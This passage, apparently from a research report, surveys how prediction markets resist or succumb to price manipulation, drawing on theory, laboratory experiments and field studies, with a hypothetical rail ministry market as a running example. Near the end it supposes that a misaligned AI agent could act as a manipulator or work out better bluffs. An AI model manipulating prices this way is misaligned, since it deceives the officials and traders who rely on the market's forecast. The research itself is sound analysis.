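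*Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) sets out the model's formulas. If the market maker's uncertainty about the value has standard deviation s, and noise traders' total order has standard deviation σ, each share bought moves the price by s/(2σ). The informed trader earns sσ/2 on average, and half of the original variance remains after trading. With s = 10 cents and σ = 100 shares, the informed trader expects to earn $5. If σ doubles to 200 shares, each share moves the price half as far. The informed trader then trades twice as much and expects to earn $10, and the price is as accurate as it was with σ = 100.

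The improvement comes from the extra profit, which pays for more research. Suppose finding out the asset's value costs $4. With the lower noise, two informed traders would earn only $2.36 each, so only one does the research. With twice the noise, two informed traders earn $4.71 each, so both do the research, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a third. Competition between the two reduces the remaining variance from half of the original to a third.

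Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who wants the price near a target and dislikes a miss in proportion to its square. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how much it might vary. They allow for the average push in advance, so it doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the push acts like noise, and more of it can make the price more accurate by attracting informed traders.

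A manipulator's trade still moves the price, as Hanson says in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the result. The improvement is an average over all the targets the manipulator might have had. If traders allow for a five-point push and the real one is 15 points, the price will probably be too high on that occasion, and the ministry may be relying on that price when it orders its trains.

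Hanson also concedes, in a chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006), that manipulation could do more harm even while reducing the average error. His example is a market on whether terrorists will attack. If the terrorists distort the price most before their largest attacks, the market may predict attacks better in general and still miss the ones that matter most. He proposes having the market forecast the damage instead of whether an attack will happen. The ministry's market might similarly forecast the cost of idle trains.

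Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, find it unsurprising that traders who know the average target can cancel its effect on the average price. They also point out that the result does not cover markets run by a scoring rule, such as the ministry's.

### What a corrector needs

The corrector in the rail example had enough money, knew the true probability, recognised the push as false and could wait to be paid. Hanson and Oprea's model makes similarly favourable assumptions, giving its traders unlimited budgets and no aversion to risk. Real traders may fall short on any of these points.

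Money is the easiest to check. The table shows what several pushes cost when b = 100, assuming each starts from the true probability and the corrector undoes it by buying No shares.

| Push | Manipulator pays | Corrector pays | Expected transfer to corrector | Corrector's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | $51.1 | $33.6 | $8.7 | 26% |
| 50% to 55% | $10.5 | $9.5 | $0.5 | 5% |
| 30% to 50% | $33.6 | $51.1 | $8.2 | 16% |
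| 30% to 36% | $9.0 | $18.2 | $0.8 | 4% |
| 5% to 25% | $23.6 | $160.9 | $14.4 | 9% |

When a manipulator inflates the price of an unlikely event, the corrector has to put up much more money than the manipulator did, because Yes shares are cheap at low prices and No shares are expensive. According to Hanson's chapter, a few traders with a lot of money, or enough traders with a little, can correct the price. But a trader with limited money also has reason to be careful. If a manipulator pushes the price from 50% to 70%, a corrector with $100 who sizes its bet to maximize the long-run growth of its money would stop at about 60%, even though it knows that 50% is right. Other traders would have to move the price the rest of the way.

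Researching the true probability may cost a trader more than correcting the price earns. Nobody would spend $10 on research to win the $8.7 for undoing the first push in the table. For small distortions, the reward is roughly proportional to the square of the distortion's size. The five-point push is a quarter the size of the 20-point one, but correcting it pays only about a seventeenth as much, so traders will tend to leave small distortions alone. Relatively few traders may be able to correct even large ones. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites a field study by Bossaerts and colleagues in which informed traders were a small minority of participants. Markets with some informed traders produced better forecasts than markets with none. Cheaper research should help, and a related model in *reputation markets* finds that assessments become harder to manipulate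 as the cost of information falls.

Telling a manipulator from a better-informed trader is even harder. Suppose nine in ten purchases that move this market from 50% to 70% come from traders with good evidence that 70% is right. The tenth comes from a manipulator, in which case the right price is still 50%. After seeing such a purchase, a trader with no evidence of its own should estimate 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. It will sell only until the price falls to 68%, which leaves 18 of the manipulator's 20 points in place. If the buyer was informed, the same selling pushes the price two points below the correct 70%.

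Huang and Shoham analyze a manipulator who trades first and an honest trader who follows. If the honest trader knows it is following a manipulator, it ignores the trade, and the manipulation fails completely. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator does best to trade as if it had the strongest possible evidence, and the honest trader believes it. If the honest trader is only suspicious, the manipulator varies which strong evidence it pretends to have, because always pretending to have the strongest would give it away when honest traders rarely have evidence that good.

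Traders who want only profit make the signals harder to interpret. Chen and Pennock describe how a trader who expects several turns may bluff, first pushing the price the wrong way and then profiting from the traders it misled.

Finally, correctors must be willing to wait for their money. The rail contract pays out at the end of 2028, two years after the ministry has to decide. A return of 26% over two years is about 12% a year, which should attract correctors. Undoing the push from 50% to 55% returns 5%, or only 2.6% a year, and a safe deposit may well pay more. A corrector could sell sooner if others brought the price back, but it can't be sure they will. Refunding bets when the ministry chooses another option weakens the reward further.

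### Order books

Kalshi and Polymarket use an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A manipulator raises the price by buying the cheapest offers until only more expensive ones remain. The cost depends on what other people have offered to sell, which may be very little when trading is quiet.

An order book also has no operator willing to lose money to the traders. As Chen and Pennock explain, one trader's gain is another's loss. If everyone were rational and wanted only profit, nobody would trade, because anyone willing to take the other side presumably knows something. Careless traders and manipulators give informed ones a reason to trade, so Hanson and Oprea's argument matters more here than in a market whose operator already pays for information.

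Traders who fear an informed buyer also make a manipulator's job easier by raising or withdrawing their offers when a large order arrives, which can move the price further than the purchase alone would. On Polymarket, however, offers are usually spread over several prices. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured the ten best price levels on each side and found that the best level held a median of 13.6% of the total, compared with 10% if the spread were even. A manipulator in a typical market therefore keeps meeting new offers as it pushes the price up.

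In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimate the dollar amount of one-sided trading per price move that reaches the news. They linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to news articles, then divided the one-sided trading that accompanied a five-point move by the share of such moves after which an article quoted the market's odds. The result was $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets were cheaper to move but journalists quoted them less often.

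This figure measures money traded, and a manipulator could lose far less. In the rail example, the manipulator spends $51 and expects to lose less than $9. News may also have caused many of the moves, and moving a price without news might take more or less money. I would treat the figure as a rough guide to the capital a manipulator needs, not as the cost of producing a headline.

### Position limits

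A *position limit* caps how much of a contract one trader may hold. With b = 100 and a limit of 30 shares, a single account can move the price from 50% to at most 57.4%, however much money it holds. The limit must be a fixed amount, because a cap set as a percentage of each account, like the one in Prediction Arena, protects the account from one bad bet but lets a larger account move the price further.

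The same limit applies to correctors. An honest trader who knows the true probability is 70% can't push the price past 57.4% either. A manipulator with three accounts can buy 90 shares and push the price to 71%, and three correctors must then trade up to their own limits to bring it back. A position limit makes the number of accounts matter more and money matter less. That helps the honest side only if the operator can stop one participant from posing as several, which is difficult when the participants are software.

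Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets with strict limits on stakes, as *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes. That evidence may not apply to large markets where one trader can stake millions.

Hanson's chapter suggests also using limits to stop traders from sabotaging the event itself. Suppose an employee will gain $200 in reputation if a project finishes on time, and the firm thinks a $100 stake in success is enough to keep the employee honest. The firm can then let the employee hold bets that gain up to $100 from a delay. A similar rule for the rail contractor's staff would keep them from profiting by delaying the line, but it would not stop them from pushing the price.

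Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in one turn. A manipulator who pretends to have extreme evidence needs many turns to express it, while honest traders usually finish sooner. The operator can therefore stop the market once all but one trader has finished. In simulations with two traders, stopping then cut the error to as little as a tenth of what it would have been if trading had continued. It helped less when the honest traders' evidence was also strongly favourable, because they then looked much like the manipulator.

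### A manipulator with money to lose

A manipulator's losses discourage it and pay other traders to correct the price. If it does not care about money, the losses still pay those traders but no longer discourage it. Huang and Shoham's manipulator cares only about the final price, and if it trades last, it can set that price as high as it likes, even when everyone knows what it is doing. If a ministry announces that it will read the price at noon on a certain day, such a manipulator has a reason to buy heavily at 11:59. Michael Abramowicz, in Hahn and Tetlock's book, raises the idea of ending the market at a random time, which would give other traders a chance to correct the price.

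Some manipulators lose money in the market but profit overall. Chen and Pennock describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader distorts one market to mislead a rival, then profits from the rival's mistake in a second market. The train manufacturer in the rail example could treat its losses as a sales expense. Moving the price from 30%, the true probability, to 36% would take it past the ministry's threshold of 35%. Even with b at 100,000, the manufacturer would put up about $9,000 and expect to lose $800 of it, which is very little compared with an order for trains. A trader who corrects the price expects to gain the same $800, but has to put up $18,000 and wait two years.

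If correctors do respond, the outcome depends on who runs out of money first. To hold the price at 36%, the manipulator has to buy a Yes share at 36 cents for every No share that a corrector buys at 64 cents. The correctors therefore need about $1.78 for each dollar the manipulator has. At a price of 70%, they would need only 43 cents. A manipulator with a large share of the money can keep a low price somewhat too high for a long time, even if its opponents know what it is doing. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could destroy a market's value as a forecast.

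## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

Economists have tested these arguments by having students trade in small markets and paying some of them to manipulate the price. The experimenters choose the asset's value and the clues traders receive about it, so they can calculate what an accurate price would be. The results conflict. In two experiments, manipulators tried to make the forecasts worse but failed. In another, where the manipulator could not lose money, the price no longer had any measurable connection to the best available estimate.

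### A push that everyone expected

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports eight sessions with 96 students. The asset had three possible values. Half the traders learned one of the two wrong values and the other half learned the other, so their combined information identified the true value. In the manipulation sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, and all the traders knew this.

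The manipulators bid higher, but the other traders offset the effect, and the accuracy of the price did not measurably change. This fits Hanson and Oprea's theory, in which traders adjust in advance for the manipulation they expect. If half the traders want a high price and everyone knows it, a high bid reveals little about the asset's value.

This was a fairly mild test, however. Deck and colleagues point out that the manipulators bore the losses from their own trades, which gave them a reason not to trade too aggressively. The same few people also made all the trades within a session, so the comparison effectively rests on only eight groups and could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

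### Observers who forecast from the market

A manipulator usually wants to change what somebody outside the market believes, so Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added five observers who could not trade. Eight traders exchanged tickets that were equally likely to pay 100 or nothing. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. The observers had no clues, but they watched the trading and earned 250 units for correctly guessing what the ticket would pay.

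In the manipulation sessions, four of the eight traders shared a target of 0 or 100, which changed from round to round. Each of the four earned 40 units for each of the five observers who guessed the target. They also kept their trading profits and bore their losses. Tila and Porter report in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information* that the manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when the target was 100 and did not affect it when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

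A free-rider problem weakened the manipulators' incentives. Suppose one manipulator could win over one observer by making trades that lose 60 units. Each of the four manipulators would gain 40 units, or 160 in total, but the one who made the trades would end up 20 units worse off. Each would therefore rather leave such trades to the others. Deck and colleagues note that the bonus in the 2006 experiment created the same problem.

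Two other features of the design could have hidden some harm. The target matched the truth in half the rounds, and a successful push in those rounds would have made the observers more accurate, which could offset damage in the other rounds when results were averaged. The observers also had to answer 0 or 100, so a push that moved an observer's belief from 60% to 67% would not have changed the answer. A shift of that size could still matter to a ministry that acts when a forecast crosses a threshold.

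Tila and Porter then showed that the observers' resistance depended on how much of the market they could see. The original observers had watched every bid, every *ask* (an offer to sell) and every trade as it happened. Tila and Porter showed only the price histories from the same sessions to new observers, some working alone and some in groups of three. When the histories came from markets with manipulators, neither the individuals nor the groups did better than a coin flip. Since the clues and trades were the same, the useful information had been in the market, but the new observers did not get it from prices alone. A minister who receives only a final percentage is in a position closer to theirs than to that of the original observers.

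### One manipulator with nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues thought the earlier manipulators had failed because their incentives were too weak, so they designed their own experiment to favour the manipulator. They kept the eight traders, the asset worth 100 or nothing, and the clues that were right two times in three. The best estimate in each round combines all eight clues. Each clue pointing to 100 doubles the odds that the asset is worth 100, and each pointing to 0 halves them. Five clues for 100 and three for 0 therefore give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and six against two give 16 to 1, or 94%.

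In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined the market. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and held a third of the money in the market, with 1,200 units of cash against 300 for each ordinary trader. The manipulator's pay depended only on how the observers each divided 100 units between the two outcomes, not on trading profits or losses. The manipulator earned $12.50 for a round in which the observers put everything on the wrong outcome and $6.25 if they split their units evenly, so making the price uninformative was enough to earn half the maximum.

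Two comparison sessions had no manipulators. Each trader had 300 units of cash in the first and 450 in the second, matching the manipulated market's total of 3,600. The correlation between the average price and the best available estimate was 0.69 in the first session and 0.59 in the second. It was 0.02 in the session with manipulators, so the extra cash alone cannot explain the drop.

The manipulators mostly made the price uninformative, without pushing it far in the wrong direction. These were the average prices:

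| True value of the asset | No manipulator | Manipulator active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 70.7 | 59.2 |

Worthless assets were slightly cheaper with a manipulator in the market, so their prices were closer to their true value. But the price of valuable assets fell more, which made the market less informative by cutting the gap between the two from about ten points to four. The market was a weak guide even without a manipulator, since worthless assets had an average price of 60.5.

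These manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds they took part in, although in theory manipulation should be expensive. The ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average. If eight traders lose 27 units each, the manipulator gains about 216 units, a return of 18%. The manipulators could do this because they knew the true value, which let them profit from other people's mistakes while still confusing the observers. In the last four rounds, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat.

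### Who the manipulators fooled

Thirty observers watched the manipulated market. Ten had observed an earlier session, ten had traded in one and ten were new. The newcomers' investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they tended to back the wrong outcome and would probably have earned more by ignoring the market. The two experienced groups had correlations of −0.09 and −0.12, which are indistinguishable from zero.

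Experience therefore kept observers from being systematically wrong, but it did not help them find the right answer. New observers followed price movements, while experienced observers went slightly against those movements, apparently out of suspicion. Going against the price makes sense if the manipulator usually pushes it the wrong way, but it fails if manipulators sometimes push it the right way or hold it still.

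This evidence comes from a single session per treatment. Deck and colleagues ran only one so that every observer would have the same information and experience. But because the thirty observers all watched the same group of traders, their judgments amount to only one test of whether markets resist manipulation. An unusually bad group of traders could have produced much of the result.

The four rounds without a manipulator in that session are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the manipulators' own trades may not account for the whole fall in the correlation. The best available estimates in those rounds were 6%, 80%, 94% and 98.5%, but the average prices were 56, 63, 56 and 61, so the price barely responded to the clues. The traders may have been bad at using their clues. Or they may have traded more cautiously because they knew that a manipulator could be present, much as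 managers in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* made less use of prices when they merely suspected manipulation.

### Why outstanding offers stayed informative

Deck and colleagues found that unaccepted offers still contained information after prices had stopped being useful. Manipulators took part in 57.4% of trades but placed only 22.0% of bids and asks. In about half of their rounds, they mainly accepted other people's offers. In one round, a manipulator took part in more than 80% of trades without placing a single ask, and the price stayed flat. Prices thus reflected the manipulators' choices, while most unaccepted offers still came from traders with honest clues.

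A simple measure of those offers is the number of outstanding bids minus the number of outstanding asks. With a manipulator active, it averaged −1.88 when the asset was worth 100 and −4.00 when it was worth nothing, a statistically significant difference. The five observers who earned the most in the manipulated market relied on this measure and paid little attention to prices. The five who earned the least followed prices and interpreted the offers backwards. Because these observers were selected after the event by how much they earned, luck must explain some of the difference between the two groups.

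An observer needs to know whether a manipulator is active to interpret the measure correctly. In rounds without a manipulator, it averaged 1.84 for a valuable asset and −1.92 for a worthless one. But a reading of about −1.9 was also typical of a valuable asset in a manipulated market. Heavy trading is a hint of manipulation, since volume averaged about 26 trades a round with a manipulator and 16 without, but in a real market news can also cause a burst of trading.

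A manipulator who knows that observers are watching the offers can try to distort those instead of prices. Tila and Porter report that the manipulators in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues affected bids and asks more than prices. They pushed bids up when they wanted the observers to guess 100 and asks down when they wanted a guess of 0. The observers still forecast well, so distorted offers need not mislead people who can also see which offers other traders accept. Deck and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit observers who trust the offers.

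### A robot that bought early and sold later

The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' market knew the truth. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, tested an uninformed manipulator, a simple program that always bought ten shares early in the round and later sold them along with the four it had started with. Twelve students traded the asset, which was worth 125, 375 or 525 units, in five-minute rounds. The experiment was much larger than the others, with 432 students in 36 sessions.

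Veiga and Vorsatz distributed information in three ways. Either six or all twelve traders learned one value that the asset did not have, or four traders learned its exact value and the other eight learned nothing. The robot significantly raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and four traders knew this. The average price was then 303, compared with 234 without the robot.

The uninformed traders knew that some traders had exact information, so they could mistake the robot's early purchases for an insider's. Some then raised their estimates and bought as well. When nobody had exact information, a purchase was weaker evidence and the robot had less effect.

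The four insiders knew the price was far too high, but the rules did not let them sell shares they didn't own. Once they had sold the 16 shares they started with between them, they could do nothing more to bring the price down. Even without the robot, the last price averaged 213, when the true value was 125.

The distortion had mostly disappeared by the end of the round. The last price averaged 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the robot was selling its own shares by then, so correction by other traders was not the only cause. A manipulator that bought and held might have kept the price up longer.

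One significant result among nine comparisons is also weak evidence by itself. If the robot had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% test about 37% of the time. The result is more believable because it appeared where the theory predicted and because a related experiment found a stronger effect. In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2009), only three of twelve traders knew the asset's value, and each trader started with two shares instead of four. The robot's ten purchases therefore equaled 42% of the traders' shares, up from 21%. When the asset's value was low, the robot raised the last price as well as the average price.

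There was also no sign that the robot lost money by manipulating the market. It earned an average of 1,391 to 1,502 units a round, depending on how information was distributed, while a trader who did nothing would have earned 1,367. The difference between its earnings and those of uninformed human traders was not always statistically significant.

Some of the traders misled by the robot had accurate information. When all twelve traders had partial clues and the asset was worth 125, half of them knew only that it was not worth 375. They had to decide between 125 and 525, and early buying suggested 525. These traders' average earnings fell from 339 units a round without the robot to 5 with it. Their true but incomplete clue made them easier to mislead because it ruled out the moderate value.

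### Does the order of trading matter?

All these markets let people trade whenever they liked. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested markets run by a scoring rule, like the ministry's, and compared free trading with a fixed order of turns. The fixed order produced more accurate prices. Having participants report probabilities directly instead of buying and selling contracts made no significant difference.

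Jian and Sami tested whether ordinary traders would hide or misrepresent what they knew to make more money. They did not pay anyone to mislead observers. In theory, the temptation is strongest when traders hold *complementary* information, which is worth more together than separately. Suppose the rail line will open on time only if both the tunnel and the signals are ready, and one trader knows about the tunnel while another knows about the signals. Each has a reason to let the other reveal something first.

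In the markets with a fixed order, traders with complementary information delayed more, as predicted, and prices took longer to reflect what they knew. But Jian and Sami found no support for the prediction that these traders would also bluff more. In markets with free trading, none of the theory's predictions held. These results are mildly reassuring about human traders who want profit. However, the traders may not have worked out the best bluff, and a more capable AI agent might.

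An operator of AI forecasters could easily impose a fixed order. However, Huang and Shoham's analysis shows that a manipulator who does not care about money can set the final price if it has the last turn. The order would therefore have to be random and kept secret, so that nobody knows in advance whose turn is last. Jian and Sami's results do not show whether such a market would keep the gain in accuracy.

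### Why the experiments disagree

The size of the manipulators' budget does not explain the conflicting results. Manipulators made up half the traders in both experiments where they failed to reduce accuracy, but Deck and colleagues' manipulator succeeded with only a third of the money. That manipulator bore no losses, had no partners to leave the work to, knew the truth and always wanted the observers to be wrong. Deck and colleagues introduced these advantages together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered most. A useful next test would be the same market with a manipulator who bore losses, or one who held a tenth of the money instead of a third.

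A misaligned AI agent could resemble any of these manipulators. If it is a train manufacturer's model and everyone knows that the manufacturer wants more orders, other participants can allow for its bias, as the students did in 2006. If its only goal is to influence the ministry's decision and nobody knows which decision it favours, it is more like Deck and colleagues' manipulator. If an operator gives ten agents equal budgets, at least no agent will have a third of the money unless it controls several accounts.

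| Experiment | Manipulator's share of the market | Did it bear its losses? | Did others know its direction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Half the traders | Yes | Yes, always upwards | Higher bids, but no measurable change in accuracy |
| Oprea and colleagues | Half the traders, with half the starting cash | Yes | The target changed between rounds | Average price 7 points higher when the target was 100; observers no less accurate |
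| Deck and colleagues | One trader with a third of the money | No | No, and its tactics varied | Correlation of price with the best estimate was 0.02, against 0.69 and 0.59 without manipulators |
| Veiga and Vorsatz | One robot, buying 10 shares when the traders held 48 | Losses could not change its fixed plan | They knew a robot was trading, but not its plan | Average price of 303 against 234 in one situation; no significant effect on the last price |

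## How long distortions last in real prediction markets

A round in a laboratory market usually lasts a few minutes, which is too short to show whether a false price would survive overnight or for a month. Older studies of real markets found that traders undid most pushes to the price within minutes, hours or a few days. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in which more than half of a small push remained after two months.

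### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

American racetracks pool the money bet on a race, take a cut and divide the rest among the people who backed the winner. The odds on a horse therefore depend on its share of the pool. If a horse has $2,000 of a $20,000 pool, an extra $1,000 raises its share from 10% to 14.3% and makes it look stronger.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested whether other bettors would follow such a bet. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets moved the odds visibly and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and could easily have been chance. The 1996 working paper version had concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for information. The published version concludes more cautiously that some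 bettors apparently made this mistake and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes, but Camerer had withdrawn the money after about 12. A manipulator in a prediction market usually leaves its money in, and with an automated market maker the price then stays put until somebody trades. The racetrack experiment tested whether other people would follow a manipulator's bet, which is little evidence of whether they would correct the odds. Rasooly and Rozzi also point out that horses race repeatedly, so regular bettors probably had a settled view of each horse's chances and little reason to learn from a stranger's bet.

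### Suspected attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied cases in which the money stayed in the market. On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. The exchange said that one investor's large sales had caused the fall. Five minutes after the selling began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A smaller attack on 13 September lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes and had a measurable effect for another 45 minutes.

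Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the October seller would have lost over 10% by buying the contracts back at the prices that followed. But the position was only about $20,000, and the press covered the attack widely, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the seller wanted publicity, it hardly mattered that prices recovered quickly.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected prices from New York's election betting market between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet $158 million there, in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and each side accused the other of moving the odds to impress voters. The data cover 52 elections and include 46 newspaper charges of foul play. Of these, 27 alleged sham bets, either between confederates or offered by a bettor who withdrew as soon as somebody accepted. Prices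 changed little or not at all around those charges.

The other 19 charges were that partisans had bet real money to move the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by two points on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. It rose by about 12 points over the two days of an alleged Democratic attack, then fell back sharply. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the effect of alleged Democratic attacks was smaller but lasted longer, and the price was still above its earlier range five days later. The analysis stops at five days because half of these alleged attacks came within four days of the vote.

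Accusations of manipulation in newspapers are a poor sample of actual manipulation. Reporters are most likely to suspect foul play when the odds jump for no visible reason, and such a jump may well fade whether or not a manipulator caused it. A manipulator who moved the odds too slowly for anyone to notice would not appear in the data. Both effects make recovery look faster than it was. Real news could also have caused some of the moves, which would make recovery look slower.

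Before the 1999 Berlin state election, people could trade contracts on the parties' vote shares in two markets, one of them backed by a local newspaper. An email urged members of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, to buy the party's contracts and raise its predicted share to 5%, the minimum for winning seats. The party had a reason to look stronger, because supporters who expect a party to fall short may vote for another one. Trading in its contracts increased after the email, but so did trading in every other party's contracts. The email proves that somebody wanted to move the price, but the trading figures do not show how much of any movement it caused.

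### Eleven trades on the Iowa market

Rhode and Strumpf could not be sure why anyone had traded in the attacks they studied from outside, so they made uninformed trades of their own on the 2000 presidential election. They used the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa that limited each participant to $500. One of them traded on eleven evenings, about ten days apart, and used a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones index to pick which party to favour, so the trades contained no information about the election. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in these markets.

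The timing helped the manipulator, because few people were watching late in the evening and those who were would have found it hard to rule out news they had missed. On average, the trades raised the price of the favoured contract by 4%, or two cents on a 50-cent contract. Other traders undid half of this within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa market offered two kinds of contract on the same election, one on which candidate would get the most votes and one on vote shares. When the experimenter traded only one kind, the price of the other barely moved. This suggests that traders did not treat the trades as news, since news would have affected both prices. When the experimenter traded both kinds at once, as someone with inside information probably would, the distortion lasted about a day. A manipulator may therefore be more convincing if it moves several related prices together.

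The later trades moved the price further, by about 8%, and their effect also took about a day to wear off. Rhode and Strumpf found this surprising, because the market had grown and more people should have been watching it. They suggest that the newcomers were less experienced and easier to fool. Chance is another plausible explanation, because there were only eleven trades, split several ways.

### The missing comparison price

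Rhode and Strumpf had no unmanipulated price from during each attack, so they compared the TradeSports price with its level just before the attack. This is reasonable over a few minutes in which nothing else happens. But over several weeks, news moves the price more than most manipulators do, so the old price becomes a poor guide to what the current price should be.

Rasooly and Rozzi's margins of error imply that the price of a typical market in their sample moved by about 11 points over a month for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Nobody could have detected a five-point distortion in one such market, even if it had never reverted. Even the average of eleven such markets would have a standard error of about three points. The Iowa prices may have been steadier, but a study of that size could still miss a small distortion that lasted for weeks. When Rhode and Strumpf report that an effect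 is no longer statistically significant, part of it may remain, too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

A second market on the same question can supply a comparison price, as Iowa's two contracts did. The comparison works only if the manipulator leaves the second market alone and traders don't copy prices from one market to the other. If traders do copy them, both prices will be wrong, and the gap between them will understate the distortion.

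### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi solved the problem by choosing at random which prices to push. They ran their experiment on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on thousands of questions, most of them written by other users. Users could turn their winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar, and the site ranked them by monthly earnings. The prices were well calibrated: about 40% of the events priced near 40% happened, for example.

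Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups with equal probability. They pushed the price up by five points in one group, pushed it down by five in another and did nothing in the third. Every market had at least ten traders, and moving its price by five points would have cost at most 200 units, or $2. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. News should have affected the three groups equally on average, so the gap between them measured the distortion.

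Immediately after the trades, prices in the group pushed up were 10 points higher, relative to where they had started, than prices in the group pushed down. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, meaning that 25%, 31% and 44% of it had closed. The 60-day estimate is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets whose questions had already been settled, where the researchers' trades could no longer affect the price. Without those markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

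Most of the first month's recovery came in the first week. A distortion that survives the first few days may therefore last a long time, and an operator gains little by waiting a month instead of a week to read the price. Upward pushes also seemed to last better than downward ones, with about 4.4 points remaining after a week compared with 3.1, though the difference could be chance.

### Which prices recovered faster

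Recovery varied a good deal between markets. The table compares reversion after one week by type of market. For all but the first two rows, the researchers split the sample at the median.

| Feature of the market | One-week reversion with the feature | One-week reversion without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
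| More traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Larger total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Metaculus comparison is especially uncertain because only about 76 of the markets had a counterpart there. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so a market with more traders may have recovered faster for some other reason, such as an easier question. But all five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted. Among the quarter of markets with the most traders, reversion was higher still, at 37%.

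Recent trading matters because nobody can correct a price without trading, and in many of these markets nobody had traded for at least a day. Some of the distortion must therefore have lasted because traders neglected these markets. Those who could have corrected the price may have had no opinion on it, or may never have looked. Automated traders did a large share of the trading on Manifold and searched it for mispriced contracts, but they did not remove most of the distortion.

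An independent forecast helps because it gives traders something to compare the price with. Suppose a manipulator pushes the ministry's rail market from 30% to 37%. At the average rate of correction for questions that were also on Metaculus, the price would fall to 33.7% after a week, below the ministry's threshold of 35%. At the average rate for other questions, it would fall only to 35.4%, and the ministry would order the trains. Few people outside the ministry are likely to forecast the opening of one rail line, so the slower rate is more relevant. The ministry could speed up the correction by publishing its own independent estimate next to the market price.

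The comparison also helps explain why the older studies found faster recovery. People constantly discuss presidential candidates' chances, and in 2004 traders followed them closely enough to push the price of Bush's contract down by more than five points during a single debate. They had plenty of reasons to think a price of 10 was wrong.

The size of the push probably matters too. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a medium-sized push works best, because a very small one achieves little and a very large one looks implausible. They tested only one size, but one anecdote fits the idea. With the permission of Manifold's chief executive, a blogger once spent about $2 in play money to push the price of a scandal involving him from 4% to 95%. The price was back at 4% within 40 minutes. A trader who sees a price of 95% for an unlikely event knows something is wrong, but a move from 30% to 35% could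 easily come from new information.

Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the price in each market only once and never defended the change. A real manipulator could buy again whenever the price fell back, or vary the size of its trades to look less suspicious. The researchers therefore think their results somewhat understate how easy these markets are to manipulate.

### The same test with real money

Play money is a weakness of the experiment, because traders who can't cash out their winnings may not bother to correct a price. In September 2024 Manifold announced a second set of markets in a currency convertible into dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee on withdrawals. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They pushed prices by four points instead of five because a draft of their first paper was already circulating, and a series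 of five-point trades might have identified them. The average trade cost $15.72 and the largest cost $175.

With half the prices pushed up and half pushed down, the gap started at 8 points. It fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, by which point traders had undone 42% of the distortion. This looks faster than in the play-money markets, but the confidence interval for the final gap runs from about 2 to 7 points. The difference may also be due to recent trading. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, play-money prices reverted by 51% in a week, and the comparable real-money estimate was 43%. There is no evidence here that real money made traders better at correcting prices.

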